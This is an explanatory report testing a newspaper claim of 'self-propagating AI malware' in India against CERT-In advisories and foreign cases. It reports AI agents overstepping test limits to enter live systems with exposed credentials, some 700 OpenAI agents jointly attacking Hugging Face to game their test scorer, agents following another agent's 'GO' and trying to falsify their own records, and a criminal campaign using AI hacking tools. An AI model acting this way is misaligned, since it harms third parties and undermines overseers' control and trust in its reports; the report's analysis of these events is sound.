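# Self-propagating AI malware in India and abroad: the October 2026 report and the evidence behind it

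## What the New Indian Express printed, and what the words mean

A computer worm is a harmful program that copies itself from one machine to the next without a person acting each time. The first to spread widely over the internet was the Morris worm, in 1988. An ordinary worm follows steps that its author fixed in advance. In an AI worm, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses the steps while the program runs. "Self-propagating AI malware" is another name for an AI worm.

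On 22 October 2026 the New Indian Express, an English-language daily, printed an opinion column by B Ravindran and Jayat Joshi, *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*. The summary line under the headline begins "Self-propagating AI malware spotted recently in India and abroad". Taken literally, that means someone has found AI worms at large, some of them in India. The column goes on to describe other kinds of incidents: break-ins by AI programs, a criminal campaign that used AI tools, and a laboratory experiment.

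### The column and its cases

The piece argues for a policy and does not report news of its own. A month earlier, in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), Ravindran and Joshi had asked for independent checks on AI systems, tiered rules on access and compulsory reporting of incidents. The October column starts from those demands and makes the case for an Indian capacity to evaluate, monitor and investigate AI systems. It draws on five recent events or groups of events:

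- AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps by themselves, worked together in the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", in which agents under test at the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Independent researchers traced a fleet of agents on Tencent Cloud, reportedly part of an evaluation team's tests, that made more than 2,600 attempts to scrape Alibaba's mapping service Amap, at times with credentials from a public code repository.
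- In a controlled experiment at an AI laboratory, models managed important parts of the job of copying a working AI system from one device on a network to the next. The researchers called such systems "AI worms".
- AI companies told the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber incidents, that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing.
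- CERT-In itself uncovered a campaign for money against Indian entities, in which the attackers abused publicly available AI hacking tools.

None of these cases involves self-spreading malware found in India. In the Indian cases, AI agents or people using AI tools gained unauthorized access to systems, but the column doesn't describe any program that then copied itself to other machines. It mentions copying between devices only in the controlled laboratory experiment. In the summary line, "India" therefore fits CERT-In's cases, while "self-propagating" fits only the experiment.

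The second sentence of the summary urges India to act "before the next 'worm' burrows through", which implies that one already has, but the only worms the column lists are experimental. The newspaper's website also supplies the first part of the summary to search engines as the page's description, so some people will read it without the column.

Other Indian newspapers used different words for the same CERT-In warning, critical advisory CIAD-2026-0049 of 15 October. The Indian Express, in *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems*, distinguished "rogue" or misaligned agents from human attackers with AI tools. Hindustan Times made the same distinction in *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*. Mint, in *India issues first ever AI agent cyber-attack warning* (2026), reported that India had officially acknowledged the threat from AI agents for the first time. "Agent" and "attacker" accurately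 describe what CERT-In warned about, but "self-propagating malware" also implies that the software copies itself, which requires separate evidence.

### The authors

Balaraman Ravindran is a professor at IIT Madras, the Indian Institute of Technology in Chennai. He heads four bodies there, which Warrier (2026) listed in *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity*: the Department of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, the Wadhwani School of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, the Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, and the Centre for Responsible AI. He founded the last of these, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. He is also a member of that panel, an independent scientific body that the United Nations set up to tell governments what the evidence shows about AI. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates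 and serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries.

Ravindran also chaired the committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The guidelines set out seven principles, recommendations under six headings, an action plan, and practical advice for industry, developers and regulators. A second committee refined the text after a public consultation, and the government published it on 5 November 2025. The release's list of drafting committee members does not include Jayat Joshi, who shares the byline of both columns.

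Ravindran, who co-wrote the column, helped to write India's current framework and leads a research centre in the field where the column asks for more capacity. Ravindran therefore knows the subject well but also has some stake in what the column recommends.

Ravindran is not usually alarmist about AI. In the interview with Warrier, published three weeks before the October column, the professor called it fear-mongering to say that AI has only frightening outcomes, and blamed the West for spreading that story to protect its lead. Ravindran's own "biggest fear" was that people would rush to deploy AI before it was ready. The body of the column is close to that view, although the summary line suggests a different article. It focuses on tests that ran past their limits and organisations that failed to notice, which are human failures of preparation.

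### Malware, worms and agents

Malware is software made to enter, damage or misuse computers without their owners' permission. A program that locks a hospital's files for ransom is malware, but an accounting program that deletes them through a bug is not, because its maker did not intend the damage.

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. It runs on one machine, finds another it can get into, then copies itself there and starts the copy, which does the same. A computer virus, in the strict sense, attaches itself to a file and usually waits for somebody to open it. A worm does not have to wait, so it can multiply quickly. If every copy infects two more machines an hour and keeps running, one infected machine becomes three after the first hour, nine after the second and more than 59,000 after the tenth. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines, but the early growth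 makes worms hard to catch up with.

An AI agent is a program built on a language model, with a goal and tools for pursuing it. The tools may let it search the web, write and run code, or log in to other computers. Hindustan Times explained that a chatbot answers a question and waits, whereas an agent can work for hours and try one approach after another. An agent is not necessarily malware. Companies sell agents that book travel and repair software, but the same agent can become an intruder if it goes beyond its task or if its user tells it to break in.

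Many of these break-ins involve credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system. Anyone who presents a credential can get in, because the system has no other way to distinguish the owner from a thief. Programmers sometimes publish code with credentials left in it, and an agent that finds one can get in without exploiting a software flaw.

### Where the model runs

Whether an AI program can spread depends a good deal on where its model is stored. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run a copy. Running the model to get output is called inference, and it takes memory and computing power. OpenAI and similar companies keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the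 maker's servers.

Suppose an agent uses a password it has found to log in to a company's database. The model usually keeps running in its developer's data centre, exchanging only commands and answers with the database. If the developer shuts the model down, the intrusion ends, though this doesn't undo what the agent has already changed or stolen. The agent has broken in but has not copied itself, so it is not a worm, even if it enters a hundred systems this way.

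To spread in the full sense, an AI worm needs a way to run its model, a step called inference. It can carry the model's weights with it, but then it has to move a large file and find machines powerful enough to run it. A fairly small open-weight model of 7 billion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. Storing the numbers less precisely can cut that to about a quarter. Even then, the model would be nearly 900 times as large as the main file of WannaCry, the best-known worm of the past decade, which was under 4 megabytes. Alternatively, the worm can copy only a small program and have each copy send its questions to a model running elsewhere, but it then depends on a server whose operator may notice the requests and cut them off.

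### WannaCry, an ordinary worm

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017 and within days had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted the files on a machine and demanded payment in bitcoin to unlock them. British hospitals cancelled appointments, and factories stopped work. The worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows' network file-sharing software, without anyone having to click on anything.

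A person breaking into a network by hand, by contrast, looks at what is there, tries a password, reads a document that mentions another server, and changes the plan when something fails. This takes hours or days of skilled work for each victim. WannaCry's developers chose its method before releasing it, and every copy repeated that method on whatever machine it reached. The method took seconds when it worked, but a copy could not devise another when it failed.

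That rigidity gave defenders two ways to block the worm. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw in March 2017, two months before the outbreak, and WannaCry could not use the flaw to enter a patched computer. The patch did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted. Each copy of the worm also began by trying to contact a particular web address, which nobody had registered, and stopped if it got an answer. The British security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address, and because every copy ran the same check, this stopped all the copies that could reach it.

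A worm that contains a language model might not have this weakness. If one way in were closed, the model could look for another, as a human intruder does, and two copies of the worm could behave differently. Patching would still close each flaw, but closing one flaw might not stop the worm. Patching also doesn't protect against an exposed password, which its owner has to find and replace.

The model would also slow the worm. Gopal's *Taming ‘unsupervised children’* reports Hutchins's remark that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Inference takes time at every step of an attack, which gives defenders longer to react. How far the added flexibility makes up for the lost speed is an empirical question, and the answer will change as models get faster and smaller.

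### Four questions for every case

The phrase "self-propagating AI malware spotted" contains four separate claims, and it helps to test them one at a time:

1. Was there software made to do harm?
2. Did it copy itself from machine to machine?
3. Did an AI model choose its steps while it ran?
4. Was it found outside a laboratory?

Whether software counts as malware depends on its purpose, so an agent that oversteps during a test does not become malware just because it causes damage. Toolkits for security testers are harder to classify, because criminals can use the same programs to probe other people's defences. It is fairest to judge these by what the people who deployed them wanted them to do.

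For the second question, a copy counts only if the agent made it and it runs on the new machine and can continue from there. A thousand agents that a company starts on its own servers don't count, because the company made those copies. Remote access to other machines doesn't count either, however many the agent reaches.

The words "while it ran" matter in the third question because AI can help make a worm without steering it. Criminals can ask a chatbot to write a worm, and the result may be dangerous, but once released it follows fixed code like any other worm. In the fourth question, a laboratory means a setting where the experimenters control the machines or have the machine owners' consent. An agent that leaves its test environment and enters a stranger's live system has left the laboratory, even if the developer only meant to run a test.

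For WannaCry, the answers are yes, yes, no and yes. Its creators built it to lock files for ransom. It copied itself across networks with no one directing it. It used no model, since every step was in its code before release. It infected computers in hospitals, factories and offices whose owners had not consented. For the New Indian Express's summary line to be true, all four answers would have to be yes for a single piece of software found in India.

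## What CERT-In reported in October 2026

Both Indian cases in the column come from one critical CERT-In advisory, CIAD-2026-0049, "AI Agents as Attack Vectors". CERT-In issued it late on Thursday 15 October 2026 and posted it on its website, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. The full title, which appears in Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*, covers AI agents that gained unauthorized access while developers were evaluating them and people who misused open-source AI tools to attack Indian systems.

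CERT-In wrote that in these incidents "the attacker was an AI agent", according to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026). CERT-In's definition of an agent does not include self-copying, so the phrase does not imply that the attacker was a worm.

Six days before it ran the column, The New Indian Express published a news-agency report on the advisory, *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*. The report describes unauthorized access by agents and quick attacks by criminals using AI tools. It doesn't mention malware that spreads by itself, so the wording of the summary line did not come from that report.

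CERT-In learned of the incidents in three ways, Hindustan Times reported: AI companies came forward, CERT-In's investigators examined suspicious activity after the event, and they searched for intruders before anyone had raised an alarm, a practice called threat hunting. The evidence varies with how an incident was found. A developer reviewing its own test can usually read a record of each step the agent took, while investigators of a break-in by strangers have to work from traces on the victim's machines and whatever they can learn about the attackers' servers.

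### Agents that went beyond their tests

CERT-In said it had received "multiple voluntary disclosures from AI model providers", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*. The providers, which build and run AI models, reported that during research and evaluation on the internet, their models had reached Indian organisations' live systems, meaning those used for actual business rather than copies set up for practice.

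Once inside, the agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. The journalist Aryan quoted the relevant passages at length in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, and nothing in them suggests that an agent changed, deleted or published a record. Reading the files was still a breach for anyone whose personal details were in them.

The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that organisations had left exposed. CERT-In named three places where this happened:

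- Application configuration. A program that uses a database needs the database's address and a password, and developers often keep both in a settings file. Anyone who can open the file can then open the database.
- Public code repositories, where programmers share their work. A programmer who publishes a password by mistake may delete it the next day, but the repository keeps the earlier versions, so the password stays in the history.
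- Permissive cloud service roles. A role is a set of permissions that a cloud service gives to a user or program. If the role is too broad, somebody with no business reading a company's records may be able to read most of them.

Sandeep Shukla, director of the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, told The Indian Express that none of the attacks had used sophisticated AI to find previously unknown flaws, and that the lesson was about organisations "failing to do their job". Jaydeep Singh of the security company Kaspersky told the same newspaper that attackers had got in through valid accounts, public-facing applications and trusted relationships in over 80 per cent of the attacks Kaspersky investigated worldwide in 2025. That figure covers only one company's cases, but it suggests that the agents got in the same way human intruders do.

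CERT-In said that AI had found and exploited the weaknesses "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers". This is believable, since an agent can read thousands of files without stopping. But the newspaper accounts give no measurements to support the comparison, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

According to CERT-In, the models' actions "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks" in each disclosed case. This could mean that an agent broke an explicit rule against touching outside systems, or that its developer never wrote such a rule and the agent, stuck on a problem, used a password it came across. CERT-In advises developers to state for every task which systems an agent may touch, which suggests that some had left this vague.

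The agents also worked out the same exposed credential more than once and reused it in separate operations. An agent usually starts a new run with no memory of earlier ones unless its developer supplies notes, so if two runs end up with the same credential, both probably found it the same way. In that case, other agents can keep finding the credential while it remains exposed. The published wording doesn't make clear whether these operations belonged to one developer or several, or how much time passed between them.

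In every disclosed case, the organisation failed to notice the access and learned of it only after the AI company had reviewed its own tests and reported what it found. Yash Kadakia, founder of the AI security consultancy Sky Brigade, told The Indian Express that this was the "most damning line in the advisory". The likely reason, which Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis gave in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026), is that an intruder with a working credential sets off no alarm. Aryan writes that "most" of the companies were unaware, but the other accounts of the advisory agree that none detected the access.

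### The firm in Noida

On 22 October, the day the column appeared, an unnamed senior government official gave some details that CERT-In had left out. According to the Indian Express article *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, the official said that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that most of the affected organisations were in IT services and financial services.

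The official described two incidents. In one, agents were doing research and evaluation with information from an American company. An IT services firm in Noida, on the edge of Delhi, had done back-office work for that company. The agents got past the restrictions on their task and reached systems linked to the Indian firm, where they accessed sensitive information. In the other incident, agents came across an Indian enterprise's unencrypted passwords.

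The Noida firm became a victim without having any dealings with an AI developer. Its systems could be reached because it worked for a client whose information was part of the test. India's IT industry does a great deal of such work for foreign companies, so other firms are presumably in the same position.

All of this comes from one anonymous official. OpenAI, Anthropic and the IT ministry did not respond to the newspaper before publication, and CERT-In has not publicly named any company. It is plausible that the official named the right companies, because both developers have disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations during tests. But Anthropic did not say in its July disclosure where the three organisations are, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is Indian.

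The official also said the damage was relatively limited because the AI companies had spotted the activity and alerted the government in time. CERT-In's assessment was still preliminary then. "In time" overstates how early the warning came, since agents had already read confidential records without the owners noticing.

### The four questions for the test agents

The developers were running research and evaluations. None of the software involved was made to do harm, and no account suggests that the developers meant to enter Indian systems.

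There is also no report that the agents copied themselves. They read records and reused a credential, which they could do while their models ran on the developers' own servers. If an agent had installed a copy of itself on a victim's machine, its developer would have had a strong reason to tell the victim to remove it, and CERT-In would have had a strong reason to warn everyone else. The newspapers mention no such copy in their accounts of the advisory's findings and advice. This absence isn't proof, but it is evidence that no agent copied itself, because CERT-In wrote the advisory to tell organisations what to look for.

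In these incidents, an AI model chose the steps while it ran, as an agent does, and CERT-In's warning focused on this behaviour. The incidents took place outside the laboratory, on live systems whose owners had not consented.

For the test agents, the answers are no, no, yes and yes. They show that AI models can get into real organisations on their own, which is one of the abilities an AI worm would need. The agents were not designed to be malicious, and the evidence suggests they did not copy themselves.

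### A campaign for money

The second half of the advisory covers deliberate attacks. CERT-In found "a financially motivated campaign against Indian entities" in which the attackers used freely available AI toolkits, which it called "AI-native offensive-security frameworks". Such a framework connects a language model to the kinds of programs that security testers use. A person supplies a target and a goal, and the framework can look for weaknesses, try to break in, and continue from there with little supervision.

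The main finding is that these tools cut the time between first entry and final damage "from days to a few hours". An intruder who has just entered a company's network usually still has to learn its layout, find the valuable systems and get permission to use them. People do this work one step at a time and stop to sleep, but the attackers in the Indian campaign ran several agents in parallel for hours or days at a stretch.

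Faster attacks give defenders fewer chances to respond. If a company's security staff review the night's alerts each morning, they have several chances to catch an intruder who needs four days, but one who gets in at 10 p.m. and finishes by 2 a.m. will be done before they look. The published accounts of CERT-In's comparison don't include the number of cases or exact times, so it is better to read it as an investigator's observation than as a measurement.

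Victims who had fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered new attacks within days, on a larger scale. A company may, for example, close the control panel the intruder used but leave a stolen key active. It may also have several of the problems on CERT-In's list at once, such as old test interfaces that nobody switched off, payment keys stored without encryption, and unpatched software with weak passwords. If it fixes only one, an attacker who has already surveyed the system can exploit the others. CERT-In told organisations to expect new attempts within days to weeks.

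### The lenders and "Crafty Falcon"

The October advisory does not name the industries under attack, but CERT-In said more about the financial sector in other warnings. On 9 October it had issued a separate critical advisory, CIAD-2026-0046, about attacks on non-bank lenders, digital lenders, wallet operators and other financial technology ("fintech") firms. Hindustan Times reported that the intruders stole the digital keys that a lender's systems use to send payment instructions to a bank. They used the keys to send funds to "mule" accounts, which thieves use to receive stolen money and withdraw it quickly. On the role of AI, CERT-In said only that the attackers may have used AI-assisted tools.

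In a more definite advisory on 4 November, CERT-In coined the name "Crafty Falcon" for the group behind a wave of AI-driven attacks on financial firms, according to Vengattil and Manikandan's Reuters report, *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms*. The agency did not say who belongs to the group or where it operates. It said the attackers used publicly available AI tools to automate break-ins, struck on holidays and weekends, when fewer people were watching, and returned to firms whose repairs were incomplete. It described the threat as "active and ongoing".

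CERT-In identified four of the tools, and security researchers have linked at least two of them to China. This is weak evidence of the attackers' nationality, because the tools have been freely available online. CERT-In did not describe the attacks as state-sponsored.

The campaign in the 15 October advisory probably overlaps at least in part with Crafty Falcon's, though none of the press accounts has CERT-In stating that they are the same. The descriptions match closely. In both, attackers seeking money used free AI tools and struck again at victims who had not finished cleaning up. But Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) describes the November document as an update to the 9 October warning. It lists the targets as non-bank lenders, digital lending platforms, fintech firms, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, a list that strictly applies to Crafty Falcon.

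The losses are just as hard to attribute. Vengattil and Manikandan cited a police complaint that two non-bank lenders in Mumbai had lost about $2 million on 8 and 9 October, in more than 700 instant transfers. The transfers averaged less than $2,900 each. An ordinary script can send that many in two days once a thief has the right keys, so the volume does not show that an AI agent was involved. CERT-In did not link this theft, or any other specific incident, to the group.

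In a further advisory on 20 November, CERT-In said that payment fraud had spread beyond the financial sector to vendors and to platforms that pay out money for other companies, according to Business Standard's *CERT-In flags unauthorised payment transactions, warns of AI cyberattacks*. Unauthorized transactions had also occurred at technology companies that support government-linked payments. CERT-In had found AI-driven frameworks in attacks across different sectors, but it did not say how much money was taken or who took it. "Spread" here means that criminals had begun targeting new kinds of victim. No report of the November advisories mentions a program that moved from one victim to the next by itself.

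### The four questions for the campaign

The answer to the first question is yes, judging by the purpose of the people who deployed the frameworks. They used the software to enter other people's systems and take money.

Attackers installed the frameworks on servers, aimed them at Indian organisations and collected the results. No account describes the software copying itself onto victims' machines and continuing the attack from there. Chhabra told The Indian Express that attacks with open-source tools are hard to attribute because there is "no unique malware signature to trace". Investigators of an ordinary worm have something like a signature to trace, because each infected machine holds a copy of the same program.

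An AI model seems to have largely chosen the steps in the attacks. CERT-In described agents that worked for hours or days, and frameworks of this type call a language model as they run. People set the goals, however, and someone presumably chose to attack on weekends and holidays. CERT-In has not made public how often the attackers corrected an agent or took over from it. The victims were real organisations that had not agreed to any test.

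The answers for the campaign are therefore yes, no, largely yes and yes. It matches the New Indian Express's summary line more closely than the test incidents do because the attackers meant harm, but it did not involve self-copying.

### Why repeated attacks by many agents do not make a worm

Three details in the advisory could still suggest a worm, but here they have simpler causes. Attacks came back after victims thought they had dealt with them, many agents took part, and investigators found the tools on servers in many countries.

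In the Indian campaign, the attackers returned to organisations they already knew, through weaknesses that were still open. A worm typically reinfects a computer from another infected machine, so these repeated attacks are not evidence of self-propagation. Similarly, the test agents that reused a credential relied on an exposed password that its owner had left in place between their operations.

The attackers started the parallel agents themselves, not from victims' machines, so the number they can run depends on how much computing power they have or are willing to pay for. A worm gets its computing power from the machines it infects, so each new infection gives it more.

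The difference is large even over a few hours. If an attacker runs 20 agents that each break into two machines an hour, they will have entered 400 machines after ten hours, and there will still be 20 agents. A worm whose copies each infect two machines an hour would, as calculated earlier, have passed 59,000 in the same time. Shutting down the servers that the agents run on would also stop all 20 of them, whereas every copy of a true worm has to be found and removed or blocked.

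CERT-In's reference to many countries described where the tools were running. It said that people kept misusing and renaming the frameworks, and Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* reports that many of the repackaged versions were on servers in several countries. Software often spreads this way because people download it. Singh of Kaspersky told The Indian Express that nearly a thousand installations of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, were open to the internet with no login required. That is a security problem, but people had set up those installations one by one.

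Evidence of self-propagation would show the agent's program running on a victim's machine and that machine attacking others without new orders from outside. The attacks would continue after the original servers went offline. The published accounts of CERT-In's findings contain no such observation.

### What is not public

CERT-In revealed a good deal about methods and very little about the incidents themselves. The following remained undisclosed after the October advisory, and the later ones filled few of the gaps:

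- The AI companies and models in the test incidents. Only the unnamed official has identified OpenAI and Anthropic, and nobody has said which models were involved.
- The victims. CERT-In has not named an organisation in either group of incidents.
- The sectors in the test incidents, apart from the official's mention of IT and financial services.
- The numbers. "Multiple" disclosures means at least two, but there is no count of incidents, organisations or records.
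- The dates, and how long the agents had access.
- The losses from the criminal campaign, and the identity of the people behind it.
- What happened to the data, and whether anyone told the people whose personal details the agents had read.

Whatever an agent reads goes into its model as input. If the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer keeps records of its tests, those records may well contain a copy of the Indian organisation's confidential material. The developers needed these records to discover the intrusions. Neither they nor CERT-In have said publicly whether the developers have since deleted the Indian data or kept it out of the material they use to train later models.

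Little is on record about the incidents, and the details newspapers added conflict. Mint wrote that the victims included a few government bodies, while Financial Express reported that CERT-In had identified no sectors and that the findings could not be attributed to any specific government department, bank or company. Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) refers at one point to a single Indian firm, although CERT-In's wording is "Indian organizations". The involvement of government bodies in the October incidents is best treated as unconfirmed.

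Mint also asked Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI about the advisory and got no immediate reply. According to press reports, the November advisories dealt with criminals and payment fraud and added nothing about the agents under test. The anonymous official's 22 October account therefore remains the fullest description of those incidents.

The missing count matters most for judging the scale of the problem. CERT-In knows about the test incidents because some developers reviewed their records, found the incidents and chose to report them. Other developers may not have reviewed their records, or may have found incidents and not reported them. No victim detected an agent, so there are no independent reports to check the companies' disclosures against, and agents could have entered many more Indian organisations than CERT-In has heard about.

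## AI agents that broke into systems abroad

CERT-In published few details of the test incidents in India. A larger break-in of the same kind, at Hugging Face in July 2026, is much better documented because the victim, the developer and a group of outside investigators each published an account. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote.

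Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best evidence on how the agents behaved, but OpenAI defined the period under study and could redact non-public information. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flagged. The three of them also had far too much text to read themselves, so AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", did much of the reading.

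### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got inside. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

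Some of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and OpenAI had allowed many of them to do a very large amount of reasoning.

On 8 July one of the stuck agents left a request for help in a shared service where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published no count but said the figure of 700 was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents for these tests,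 so most never used the board. Those that did mainly had hopeless tasks, since 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from the unsolved 198.

Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Greenblatt (2026) estimated in a short summary of the investigation that roughly 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

### Inside Hugging Face

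On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Exposed credentials had also let agents into the Indian organisations. At Hugging Face, the agents then found and used previously unknown flaws in the company's software. Nobody has reported the agents in India doing this.

In under 13 hours, the agents then went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face servers on which the agents had run code and four private code repositories they had downloaded.

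Hugging Face's customers were largely unaffected. The company found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names suggested a link to hacking tests, according to a timeline that the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). It found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. It announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI started investigating on 19 July because of an alert about its own network. It made the connection to Hugging Face a day later and told the public on 21 July.

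In India, by contrast, the developers knew before the victims did. Hugging Face's existing use of AI to sort security alerts probably helped it detect the agents, as did the volume of their activity, with more than 17,000 recorded actions in a few days.

### What the agents were after

All the accounts agree that the agents were trying to cheat on their test, but differ on how. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

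The second explanation fits the evidence better. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. They had also read the paper describing the test and concluded from it that the scorer would reject any flag not obtained through the intended weakness. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the intruders' actions.

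OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its flag. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

Many agents wrote that the attack fell outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. OpenAI described one that stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and resumed. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined.

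Greenblatt found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain false entries, but those the investigators found were small trials. When the agents gave a reason, it was to get past the scorer.

### Missed warnings and a lawsuit

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service they were using. OpenAI rebuilt it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

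OpenAI also had software that reads agents' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is generous, because the company had since used the incident to improve the software.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The company locked away the research model's weights, paused some of its training of new models, and began requiring monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in tests.

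California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

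Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that the incidents are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed attacks on other people's computers.

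### A fleet on Tencent Cloud

The agents in the Amap case did far less. They made 2,600-odd attempts on Alibaba's mapping service from 28 September to 8 October, according to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*. They mostly sought mundane information, such as the share of visitors arriving at each entrance of a park, museum or hospital. One agent obtained figures for the zoo in Chengdu, which showed 71 per cent of visitors arriving by the north gate, 23 per cent by the east and 6 per cent by the south-east.

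The Swarmchasers, a group of independent researchers, found the agents in the public records of a service that checks suspicious web links. They published a preliminary report on 4 October, the day they counted the most scans (1,810). Alecto Irene Perez and Ethan Elasky, who runs the company Palaestra Research, lead the group, according to Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026).

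The Swarmchasers had good evidence of where the agents ran but much weaker evidence of which model powered them. They traced nearly all the online inboxes that received the agents' results to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong, which any customer can rent. The traffic also passed through a relay with "hy" in its name, Tencent's abbreviation for its Hunyuan models. But a relay's operator can give it any name, as Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* explained. The label "claude", the name of Anthropic's models, appeared on 211 of the scans, although the code looked more like the work of Chinese models. When the researchers asked one of Tencent's models what it was, it answered "Claude" in 29 of 36 attempts.

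Tencent replied that the activity came from tests of other companies' models and that some agents had browsed websites in ways it had not intended. Tencent said it had found no deliberate coordination against any service and no confirmed intrusion into outside systems. The agents' repetitive questions look like test items, which is consistent with the reply. Alibaba does not appear to have commented publicly.

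Accounts differ on how far the agents got. Infobae's *Se descontrola una nueva flota de agentes de IA* (2026) reported that Amap's defences against automated visitors held them off, while Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) mentioned two data extractions documented by the Swarmchasers. Most attempts probably failed and a few worked. Some agents tried exposed credentials when Amap blocked them, which goes beyond ordinary scraping. But nobody has shown that an agent entered Alibaba's internal systems, so "broke into" is too strong on the present evidence.

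The Swarmchasers called the agents a fleet and avoided the word "swarm". They saw up to 15 runs at once but no sign that the runs communicated. Later they hid text on a web page inviting agents to write to them, and some did. One said its task was to check map information but would not describe the system it ran on, citing security. Replies like this make it fairly certain that language models were controlling the runs.

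### Anthropic, Google and an Australian website

OpenAI's announcement in July led other developers to check their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents. In each, a model had got into the live systems of a different outside organisation.

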